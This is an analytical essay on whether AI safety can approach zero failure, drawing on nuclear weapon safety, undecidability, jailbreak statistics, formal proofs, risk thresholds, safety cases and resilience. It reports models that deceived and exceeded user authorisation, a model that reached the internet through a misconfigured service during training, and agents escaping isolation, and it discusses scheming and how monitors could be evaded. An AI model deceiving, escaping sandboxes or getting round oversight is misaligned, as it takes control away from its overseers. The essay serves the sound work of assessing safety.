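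Nuclear engineers came to a similar view after studying accidents. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs. According to a later memo by an engineer at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, the accident damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, and only a simple low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, but accidents are too rare for this to prove much. By the 3/*n* rule, thirty accidents without a detonation would support an upper limit of about 10 percent on the chance of detonation per accident, far above one in a million.

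Weaver describes how Sandia's engineers instead studied what happens to weapons in fires and crashes. They found that circuit boards could melt and connect to the wrong places, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They showed visiting officials a room full of burned boards. The new design put the parts needed for detonation behind a barrier that blocks electricity. A switch called a strong link lets through only a signal with a complicated pattern that lightning or a short circuit would not produce. The bomb also cannot explode without a part called the weak link, which breaks before the barrier does.

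The engineers then calculated the overall probability from the parts. Live Science's *What stops nuclear weapons from accidentally detonating?* cites an Energy Department directive under which two largely independent safety subsystems provide an assurance of one in a million, and three provide one in a billion. This implies each subsystem fails about once in 1,000. If even a tenth of those failures had a shared cause, all three would fail together about once in 10,000. So the one-in-a-billion claim also depends on independence. The engineers have physical reasons to assume it, since they can check whether a fire that destroys one switch also closes the other.

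AI developers can copy parts of this approach. An agent's passwords could expire every minute unless a monitor renewed them, so a broken monitor would leave the agent powerless, much as a broken weak link leaves a bomb unable to explode. But developers know far less about how models fail than metallurgists know about how solder melts. A clever agent might also search for the equivalent of the pattern that opens a strong link, a risk that lightning does not pose.

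Safety features can also make a system less reliable or less useful. A nuclear weapon has to work whenever the president orders it to and never otherwise. Weaver recounts that the Army resisted an extra safety switch in the late 1950s because the switch might break and stop a warhead from working. A developer could make an AI system perfectly safe by never switching it on, but it is hard to make the system safe while it does something useful.

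### The "Fundamental Theorem of Security"

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker claim in their theorem that every security system will eventually fail and that no system is 100 percent secure. The first claim is much stronger, because a system that could fail may never do so, just as a ticket that could win next week's lottery may not.

Their evidence for eventual failure is a long list of forged signatures, picked locks, prison escapes, robbed bank vaults and hacked computers. They write that over thousands of years, every attempt to increase safety or security has eventually failed. This is a generalisation from examples, not a proof, and the examples are biased because historians do not record the locks that were never picked.

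No finite record of success could refute the claim either. If a system has not failed, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker advise the reader to "just wait longer", and they could still say this after it had worked for a thousand years. The claim would be more useful as a scientific generalisation if it said how long people should expect to wait.

The theorem holds if the yearly risk never falls, because even a small risk eventually leads to failure if it is repeated forever. With a yearly risk of one in 10,000, however, the system has an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. If people replace it after fifty years, the chance that it fails before then is 0.5 percent. The theorem could therefore be true of every system run forever and still pose little problem for the systems people actually use. It is a more serious problem for Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine, unless the yearly risk keeps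 falling fast enough.

The 2016 paper also contains an apparent counterexample to its related claim that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. Its introduction mentions that computers learned in 2007 to play a perfect game of checkers. A program that correctly follows a perfect strategy cannot lose unless the computer running it breaks down. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker count hardware failures among the reasons for doubting any guarantee, and they are right that no physical machine has a failure probability of exactly zero. But the remaining risk here is a faulty chip, and engineers know how to make that risk very small.

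### What undecidability rules out

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also expect "fundamental limits on verifiability" to prevent any proof that a self-improving AI will keep its values. The best-known limits of this kind come from the theory of computation. In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

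The proof is short for a safety property such as never sending an order to launch missiles. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program would ever send a launch order. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P while blocking it from sending anything, then sends a launch order if P finishes. The new program sends a launch order exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any given program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this, so the checker cannot exist.

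Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must give the right answer for all programs, but a developer only needs an answer for one. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops will clearly never launch a missile. Developers can also choose to build only programs that they can verify, as a building inspector can refuse a permit for any design whose strength the architect cannot calculate. The inspector will reject some buildings that would have stood, and a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know" will likewise reject some AI systems that are both useful and safe.

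Present models perform a limited number of arithmetical steps for each word they produce, so the calculation always finishes and Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof that they are safe. Developers cannot yet produce such a proof because nobody can summarise the joint effect of a model's billions of numbers, and nobody has a mathematical definition of harm. Both obstacles are very serious, but better methods might reduce them, whereas no method can overcome Rice's theorem.

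Self-improvement makes verification harder because each new version would need its own proof. A developer could forbid unproved changes, but a company that allowed them would probably improve its system faster.

A heading in *Security Mindset*, written by someone who has worked in computer security since 2000, says that assurance requires formal proofs and that these are "provably impossible". The text below it makes the more moderate claim that Turing's result rules out a certain standard of proof, but that people should still seek the strongest assurance they can get. The author found ways to make about 80 percent of web application vulnerabilities impossible for programmers to introduce, for example by denying them direct control of a computer's memory. Nobody had to decide whether an arbitrary program was secure, because programmers could no longer write ones with those vulnerabilities.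 The author doubts that AI researchers would accept similar restrictions.

### Jailbreaks and the record of software security

Jailbreak success rates show how far one kind of barrier, a model's safety training, is from a near-zero target. In early 2025 Anthropic reported testing a model with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. Without extra protection, 86 percent succeeded, and filters that screened both prompts and answers reduced that to 4.4 percent.

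That was a large improvement, and newer filters may do better. But a rate of 4.4 percent is 44 million times as high as one in a billion. An attacker can also try again. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 16 would succeed is

1 − 0.956^16 ≈ 51 percent

and with 100 attempts it is about 99 percent. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer. The developer can improve the odds by closing the accounts of people who keep trying, and a jailbreak is still a long way from a catastrophe, but a barrier with this failure rate cannot provide near-zero risk by itself.

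In *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues argue that AI developers are repeating the history of software security because of how they build models. Many of the worst flaws in ordinary programs arise when the computer treats data from a stranger as instructions. A language model receives its developer's instructions and a stranger's text in the same form, with no strict boundary between them. Developers also usually add safety training after a model has learned most of what it knows, just as engineers added security to the internet after it was in use.

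Jailbreaks are also easier to produce than to defend against. Bloggers can find and publish new ones with few resources, while each defence takes considerable effort and often fails against the next attack. Williams-King and colleagues note that one simple jailbreak worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months. They also cite a related problem in image recognition, where attackers can make a program misidentify a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Some 9,000 papers on this problem have not produced a satisfactory long-term defence.

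Some researchers predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled defences. The history of software partly supports this. Mistakes in handling computer memory account for about 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities, and decades of patches in older programming languages did not eliminate them. Newer languages offer some hope because they prevent most such mistakes by design. No comparable change is available yet for language models, because their usefulness depends on following instructions written in ordinary language.

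Money and care can also greatly reduce errors. Williams-King and colleagues report that professional software typically contains 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, while NASA achieved 0.01 per 1,000 in a program of 400,000 lines, at a cost of about $30 million a year. At these rates, an ordinary program of that length would contain 6,000 to 20,000 bugs, and NASA's would still contain about four, though not every bug is dangerous.

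*Security Mindset* suggests that probably no more than a few substantial programs could survive for a year if their owners offered a million dollars to anyone who found a serious flaw. An AI that could take over the world would gain far more than that by finding a flaw in its own restraints.

### What a formal proof can guarantee

A formal proof can cover every possible input, which testing cannot do. Engineers write a specification, which states exactly what a program should do, and then prove mathematically that the code always meets it. A simple program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the engineers' reasoning.

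The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, for which a team in Australia completed a proof in 2009. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools, and ruled out entire classes of common flaw. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* had explained long before that success depends mainly on designing a system to make proof feasible. The seL4 team did this, whereas AI developers train a model to perform well and only afterwards ask what can be proved about it.

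The seL4 proof also shows the limits of such guarantees. It assumed that the processor worked as its makers described, and it did not cover timing. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that let one program infer another's secrets from tiny differences in timing. The proof remained valid, but a verified program running on an affected processor could still leak data.

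The most ambitious plan for extending proof to AI is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. In its framework, a world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. Where certainty is impossible, the proof may instead set an upper limit on the probability of harm.

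If an AI controlled the valves in a chemical plant, the world model would consist of equations for temperature and pressure, and the specification might say that the pressure must stay below ten bar. The AI would propose an action with a proof that the pressure will stay within the limit, and a small program would check the proof before any valve moved. The plant's operators would not need to understand the AI. Williams-King, Bengio and colleagues find this attractive because a theorem stays true however intelligent the AI becomes.

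But a theorem about the plant's equations stays true even if a pipe has rusted and the equations no longer describe the plant. If *m* is the probability that the world model is wrong in a way that matters, and *q* is the probability of failure when the model is right, the total probability of failure is at most

*m* + *q*

A perfect proof reduces *q* to zero but doesn't change *m*, the chance that the model omits something important. If *m* is one in 1,000, the proof alone cannot show that a system meets a target of one in a billion. Showing that *m* is smaller requires observations, and the 3/*n* rule applies to those too. Engineers trust equations for pressure because those equations have worked in many other plants, but they have no equally reliable equations for how voters, soldiers or financial markets will respond to an AI's advice.

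The specification raises a similar problem, because "does not manipulate the minister" is harder to write down than "below ten bar". Williams-King and colleagues concede that the theorems people care about most involve things that are hard to formalise, such as human intentions. One response, which Bengio favours, is to have the AI remain uncertain about what counts as harm and how the world works, and reject any action that any reasonably plausible model predicts would do harm. This reduces the danger from one mistaken model, but not from effects that all the models omit, which a superintelligence might be good at finding.

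Proof is more promising for the software around an AI than for the AI itself, because a sandbox or a permission check can be small and have an exact specification, such as "no message leaves this computer". In July 2026, OpenAI relied on one internal service to isolate its agents, and the isolation might not have failed if that service had been verified. At Anthropic, models reached real companies because staff wrongly believed that the test machines had no internet access. A proof based on the same assumption would not have prevented the breaches.

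## What to aim for if zero failures cannot be guaranteed

People who accept that nobody can guarantee zero failures still have to choose a goal. They could refuse to build general AI, or build it and state how much risk they will tolerate. They could also expect failures and prepare to recover from them. Three philosophers have suggested that some safety measures do more harm than good, because they postpone a failure until AI is more dangerous.

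All four answers are compatible with premise 1 of Yampolskiy's argument, that people can live with most security losses. They differ over whether a failure leaves a second chance (premise 2), whether safety is all or nothing (premise 3), whether a failure could mean losing everything (premise 4) and whether every system eventually fails (premise 5). They also differ over the premise left unstated in the 2016 paper, that no chance of losing everything is acceptable.

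| Answer | Accepts | Denies or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Do not build general AI | 2, 3, 4, 5 and the unstated premise | Nothing, though many supporters need less than this |
| Withhold safety measures that only delay failure | 5 in its strongest form, and 4 for the most capable systems | 2 and 3 for weaker systems, whose failures people can survive |
| State a tolerable risk | 4, and the part of 5 that says no system is perfect | The unstated premise, and the part of 5 that says failure is sure to come |
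| Prepare to recover | 5 | 2 and 3, and 4 for most failures |

### Not building it

In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker rejected a ban on AGI because they saw no way to enforce it. Hardware kept getting cheaper, and someone might build the first AGI in a garage. They also thought that making everyone live like the Amish would be neither practical nor desirable. They recommended narrow AI, which they expected to provide most of the benefits anyone could want from AGI. But they noted that fear had at least temporarily reduced work on chemical weapons, biological weapons and human cloning.

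In 2024 Yampolskiy said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "The only way to win this game is not to play it." According to Fridman, Yampolskiy puts the chance that AGI will eventually destroy civilisation at 99.99 percent, with many more nines. Yampolskiy thinks defenders can keep up with AI for a while, but that the gap in ability will eventually become too big. He has since called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence.

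Without a flawless safety mechanism, the only way to guarantee zero failures is not to build the system. This choice also leaves people free to build it later.

Yudkowsky does not demand zero risk. He and Soares want an international halt because they think anyone who builds superintelligence with present methods will almost certainly kill everybody. Their book proposes that governments monitor advanced AI chips, and suggests that nobody should own more than about eight of the best 2024 chips without monitoring.

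A halt would also delay the benefits of AI, so its value depends on how much it reduces the risk. Suppose advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year through better medicine but has a 1 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. A ten-year halt would mean 50 million more deaths from the delay. It would save 80 million expected lives if researchers used the time to remove the danger completely, but only 40 million, fewer than the delay would lose, if they halved it. Someone who shares Yampolskiy's near-certainty of catastrophe, or who gives weight to future generations, would accept a halt that removed a much smaller share of the danger.

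The main objection is that a ban would not hold. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, list four ways people might survive AI. Scientists may be unable to make it extremely powerful, governments may ban it, powerful AI may have goals that leave people alone, or people may detect and disable dangerous systems. The paper describes AI development as a race that no single participant can stop. A ban would need worldwide agreement, but each country would gain by breaking it.

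Supporters of a ban don't have to be sure it will work, because any one of the four would be enough. If each had an independent 50 percent chance of working, all four would fail together one time in 16. To reduce that to one in 10,000, each would need a 90 percent chance. But the chances may not be independent, because a race that made a ban impossible could also leave companies too little time to make their systems safe.

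*AI Survival Stories* suggests that people who want a ban should be ready to campaign for one after the next serious accident. In their reply to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that this means causing accidents or letting them happen. They doubt that anger about lost jobs could have the same effect as an accident. Protests in Europe might end AI development there while the United States and China carried on, and faster growth in those countries would tempt Europe to start again. They know of no good historical example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, though they trace New Jersey's continuing ban on self-service petrol to worries about automation.

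Yampolskiy's point about garages has become less convincing since 2016. Companies train the most capable models in enormous data centres with specialised chips that very few firms can make, so inspectors would know what to look for. But researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. If the amount required halved every year, eight chips could do in ten years what takes about 8,000 today. A fixed limit on chips would therefore only delay superintelligence. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit or restrict research as well, which Yudkowsky and Soares also propose. Allowing narrow AI would make inspectors' job harder, because counting chips is easier than telling whether the system running on them is narrow.

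A government would also need strong evidence to justify such a policy. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and do not offer a theory that data could refute. A halt would hurt Mechanize's business, but its complaint still raises a practical difficulty. If no evidence could refute the theory behind a halt, governments would have no way to decide when to end it.

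A milder policy would forbid only certain steps until developers could take them safely. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's view that nobody should pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement, "unless and until it can be done safely". Companies can accept this policy more easily than a permanent ban, but somebody still has to decide what counts as safe enough.

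### When delaying a failure makes it worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that making AI safer can be a mistake even for someone who believes AI may destroy humanity. They imagine a woman starting to climb a cliff that is too hard for her. Just over a metre up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. If she falls now, she may break a few bones, but the chalk would let her reach a height from which a fall could kill her. Anyone who is sure she will fall should refuse to hand her the chalk.

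The argument about AI has four premises of its own:

- A. AI will certainly have a safety failure.
- B. The more powerful AI is at its first failure, the worse the consequences are likely to be.
- C. Safety measures can be expected to make AI more powerful by the time it first fails.
- D. People should not do things that they expect to make the world worse.

If all four are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues apply this conclusion only to measures that allow a danger to grow. Surgeons can keep sterilising scalpels, because doing so does not lead to more dangerous scalpels.

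Suppose that a failure in the second year of an AI project would kill 1,000 people, and that the number rises tenfold each year. A safety measure that postponed the failure to the fifth year would raise the death toll to a million. If the measure also had some chance of preventing the failure altogether, it would reduce the expected death toll only if the remaining chance of failure was below

1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1/1,000

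A measure that worked 99 percent of the time would still result in 10,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as doing nothing.

Safety work can lead to more powerful systems. For example, OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company hopes to train future models from the same base. Testing the model may have prevented some harm in 2026 while also helping OpenAI reach a stronger model whose failure would be worse.

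Cappelen and colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists deny premise A and expect safety to stay ahead of danger. On the paper's assumptions, they need to show more than that disasters will become less frequent, because a longer wait makes the next disaster larger. Safety has to improve faster than the danger grows, and the paper describes three obstacles to this.

One obstacle to preventing every failure is bottlenecking. Every protection depends on a person or device that can fail, such as a regulator, a programmer or an off switch, and there is probably a limit to how reliable these can become. Another is the perfection barrier. Safeguards may become disproportionately harder to improve as they need more precision, just as a darts player who can hit the bullseye may need more than ten times the skill to hit a spot a tenth of its size. Powerful systems can do damage without such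 precision. The third is fluctuation. Even if AI strengthened its own safeguards as fast as it became more dangerous, the danger would sometimes exceed the safeguards by chance, and later lapses would do more harm than earlier ones.

These obstacles make extreme reliability difficult, but they don't make failure certain. Pilots and mechanics are fallible too, so aircraft designers make sure that a single mistake rarely causes a crash. The claim that failure is certain is especially hard to defend because the paper defines a failure as an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.

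Svarc disputes a related claim in *AI Survival Stories*, that extremely powerful AI will enter destructive conflict with people. For example, he notes that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries deter each other partly because they have comparable power, and that people may be unable to deter a much more powerful AI. They agree that conflict need not end in destruction, and say they never meant their challenges as proof that alignment will fail.

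Another reply is to deny premise B by reducing the damage from a fall, for example with a net under the cliff. Cappelen and colleagues call this mitigation, and think it faces the same three obstacles and that repairing damage is usually harder than causing it. They also warn that mitigation could make the date of a failure less predictable. Suppose a failure in year five would kill a million people and one in year eight would kill a billion. If a failure that would have come in year five now has an equal chance of coming in year two or year eight, the average date is the same, but the expected death toll rises to about 500 million.

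This warning applies only if mitigation changes when a failure happens without doing much to limit the harm. If a measure kept the toll below 10,000 in any year, the date of the failure would matter far less. Cappelen and colleagues accept that some measures affect both the timing and the harm, such as handholds that help a climber stay on the cliff and let her slow her fall if she slips.

The last kind of reply, holism, is that the first failure isn't all that matters. A larger failure may teach people more, the benefits of AI may outweigh the harm, or worse disasters may be coming anyway. If a woman never breaks her wrist, her first medical emergency may be a heart attack, but that is no reason to let her break her wrist. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if the chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. They consider the benefits too speculative to rely on and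 don't think anyone can be certain that a final catastrophe is coming. They add that AI would attract more money if it seemed safe, which might bring a catastrophe sooner.

The comparison with a cliff is least convincing about what happens after a failure. A climber who falls has to start again from the ground, so without chalk all her falls will be short, but AI developers still have their chips, data and methods after a failure. OpenAI stopped using one research model after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but released GPT-6 Astra in September. If the project in the numerical example failed in year two and carried on, it could fail again in year five, and people would suffer both disasters. Preventing the first would then save 1,000 lives. An early failure is preferable only if it leads people to stop, slow down or build later systems more safely.

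The argument has attracted few published replies. It appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in July 2025, and the University of Hong Kong's record listed no citations in Scopus. Some of the most useful objections are in comments under a forum post of the abstract. One commenter admits that the argument counts against their own alignment proposals, but adds that people are rushing ahead even without a promising method. If so, premise C is doubtful, because the climber would keep going without the chalk. Another objects that the main safety measure people are arguing for is a pause or a halt. Either would keep AI weaker, so premise C does not apply to them.

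The paper is therefore most persuasive as a criticism of safety work that gives developers an excuse to keep building AI. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as policies that might follow from their argument.

Cappelen and colleagues' argument also conflicts with Yampolskiy's, because it assumes that people can survive early failures. If any failure of a general AI killed everyone, a later failure could hardly be worse, and delaying it would give people more years to live. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument applies only until a failure might be fatal. They doubt that the damage from AI has such a maximum, because a machine could torture people instead of killing them.

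### Stating a tolerable risk

Anyone who builds general AI accepts some risk, even if nobody writes it down. Stating the risk lets people compare it with other dangers and object if they find it too high. It also lets builders proceed with imperfect systems if they can show that the risk is low enough.

In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial safety, said that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if it is above one in 5,000 a year. Companies must still reduce risks below that limit as far as is reasonably practicable.

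California's SB 53, an AI law in force since January 2026, uses almost the same number of casualties. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce these risks, but it does not set a tolerable probability for them.

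Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to set their own criteria for accepting risk. They divide the main risks into measurable tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do. They must leave a safety margin, and must not proceed if they judge the risk unacceptable. They may estimate risk in numbers or in words, and the code does not set a probability that all companies must meet.

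OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's and Europe's rules, and uses Europe's term "systemic" for the risks that California calls catastrophic. When it announced the document, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. That framework concentrates on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A disaster that killed 100 people could count as catastrophic in California but fall well below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm.

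Company policies mostly refer to capabilities too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve policies meant to keep risk at an "acceptable level", the first from September 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month that the company had dropped its promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under such a rule, an unchanged model could be too dangerous to continue developing one month and acceptable the next because a rival had caught up.

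Capability limits are easier to apply than probabilities, because a company can test whether a model can design a virus but cannot easily calculate the chance that somebody will use it to do so. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using both. A company would first state how much risk it could tolerate and use that to help set its capability limits, then rely mainly on those limits for everyday decisions. If it didn't state how much risk it could tolerate, outsiders couldn't tell whether its capability limits corresponded to a one in 100 chance of disaster or one in a million.

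The physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligence. They named this probability the Compton constant after Arthur Compton, a physicist who worked on the atomic bomb. Compton reportedly would have stopped the project if the chance of a bomb igniting the atmosphere had been above about three in a million. Applied to 8 billion people, that limit would allow an expected loss of about 24,000 lives.

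The British limit would be much stricter if officials extended it to human extinction. A one in 5,000 chance each year of fifty deaths is an expected loss of one life every hundred years. For 8 billion deaths, the same expected loss would require a yearly probability of about one in 800 billion. Nobody knows how to show that an AI system meets either figure, and no realistic amount of testing would be enough for the British one.

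Even a limit that developers could show they had met might not control the total risk. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (Vredenburgh, 2025) describes risks that build up gradually, where no single development makes disaster much more likely. If every new model were allowed a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe and companies released 1,000 models, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9.5 percent. A regulator would therefore need to set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among companies, much as the designers of Concorde's safety standard divided one risk among a hundred possible failures.

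The people who set a limit should also include some who would bear the risk. A company's directors can risk their own money, but its shareholders cannot consent to extinction on everyone else's behalf. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. The body could give the three companies a common limit, but other people would still need a way to reject that limit. A law would have more legitimacy than a limit the companies set themselves. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements, but he describes them as based on capability.

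### Arguing that a system is safe enough

Companies that cannot prove how likely a system is to fail can still explain why they think it is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. In a safety case, the operator connects each claim to its evidence so that a reviewer can look for missing steps.

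*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes four kinds of argument that an AI developer could use: that the system is not capable of serious harm, that controls would stop it, that it reliably behaves well, or that other AI systems have checked it. The paper predicts that early safety cases will rely on lack of capability, but that this argument will become less useful in the long run. A developer can hardly argue that a superintelligence would be incapable of serious harm, so the developer would have to rely on one of the other three arguments.

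Writing down a safety argument can expose mistakes that a test score would hide. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not do severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims while appearing to cooperate). DeepMind had argued that a model would be safe if it lacked either stealth or situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and where it is running). The reviewers argued that a stealthy model might not need situational awareness, because someone could put the relevant facts in its instructions. They recommended showing that the model lacked both abilities. They also found that the main claim covered severe harm of any kind, although the evidence concerned only scheming inside the company.

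Some safety cases allow for errors. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers a system trained by having AI models argue against each other while people judge parts of the debate. It accepts that the system will give some wrong answers, and argues that sabotaging a research project would require a certain number of bad actions. If the system answers 10,000 questions with an error rate of one in 1,000, it will make only about ten errors, even if it chooses them to do as much damage as possible. Ten errors are tolerable if sabotage takes fifty, but far too many if a single wrong answer could release a deadly virus. This kind of argument works where premise 3 is false and harm has to accumulate.

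In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* extended the idea from releasing models to training them. OpenAI wants developers to provide structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models improve. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

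Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's guidelines are based on a permitted probability. Leaving one out may be more honest than giving a number nobody could support, but it means that whoever reviews the case decides what is "acceptable". If the reviewers work for the developer, they may feel pressure to approve a model while competitors are releasing theirs. An outside reviewer would have more freedom to reject it, as long as the developer had to follow the decision.

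### Preparing to recover

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience. They think some failures are unavoidable, and want governments to get better at handling surprises instead of relying on one forecast about AI. Their proposals include reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers, strengthening democratic institutions, and improving defences against cyberattacks and pandemics.

People can build resilience to a disaster without agreeing on its cause or probability. A hospital that can treat patients using paper records will cope better with ransomware, a malfunctioning AI agent or a power cut. A country that can make vaccines quickly is better prepared for both natural and engineered viruses. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy can support these measures, as can people who want it banned but doubt that a ban will hold.

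Resilience can conflict with other safety policies. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose attempts to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies because such limits are hard to enforce and would make everyone depend on the same few systems. A flaw in one of them could disrupt hospitals, banks and government offices at once. But if Nielsen is right that a superintelligence could help almost anyone make a weapon capable of ending humanity, letting many people have such a system would be far more dangerous than depending on a few suppliers. The better policy depends on whether the worst failures would come from shared flaws or from malicious users.

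Inside a company, resilience resembles the security practice of assuming breach. OpenAI now combines several layers of protection, including training its frontier models without live internet access and having its strongest models try to escape the training systems so that it can find weaknesses first. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September 2026, a model used a misconfigured network service to reach the internet. Monitoring software raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

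That response was much faster than OpenAI's in July, but it might not be fast enough for more capable agents. An agent that worked ten times as fast as a person could do in 18 minutes what would take a person three hours.

Resilience also requires people to manage without a failed system. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder AI becomes to remove. A company that has dismissed its accountants may be unable to pay its suppliers if it switches off its AI agents, so its managers will be tempted to leave them running. Companies and governments could keep enough trained staff to do essential work by hand and have them practise it, as pilots practise flying without automatic controls. This would be expensive, and a firm that paid for it might lose business to one that didn't.

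The main objection to resilience is that humanity cannot recover from extinction. Suppose we expect ten AI disasters over the next century that kill 10,000 people each, and also a one in 1,000 chance of extinction. Preparations that halved the deaths from the smaller disasters would save 50,000 lives, but the expected loss from extinction would still be 8 million. For someone who accepts premises 2 and 3 for superintelligence, even excellent preparation therefore leaves most of the problem unsolved.

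Preparation might also make extinction less likely if an AI could cause it only in several stages. An AI trying to take over might first need money, computers and human helpers, and better banking checks or faster incident reports could expose it before it had enough. But a superintelligence that foresaw this might wait until it could disable the monitoring and the backups. Resilience is therefore most useful against systems too weak to defeat the people and equipment that recovery depends on.
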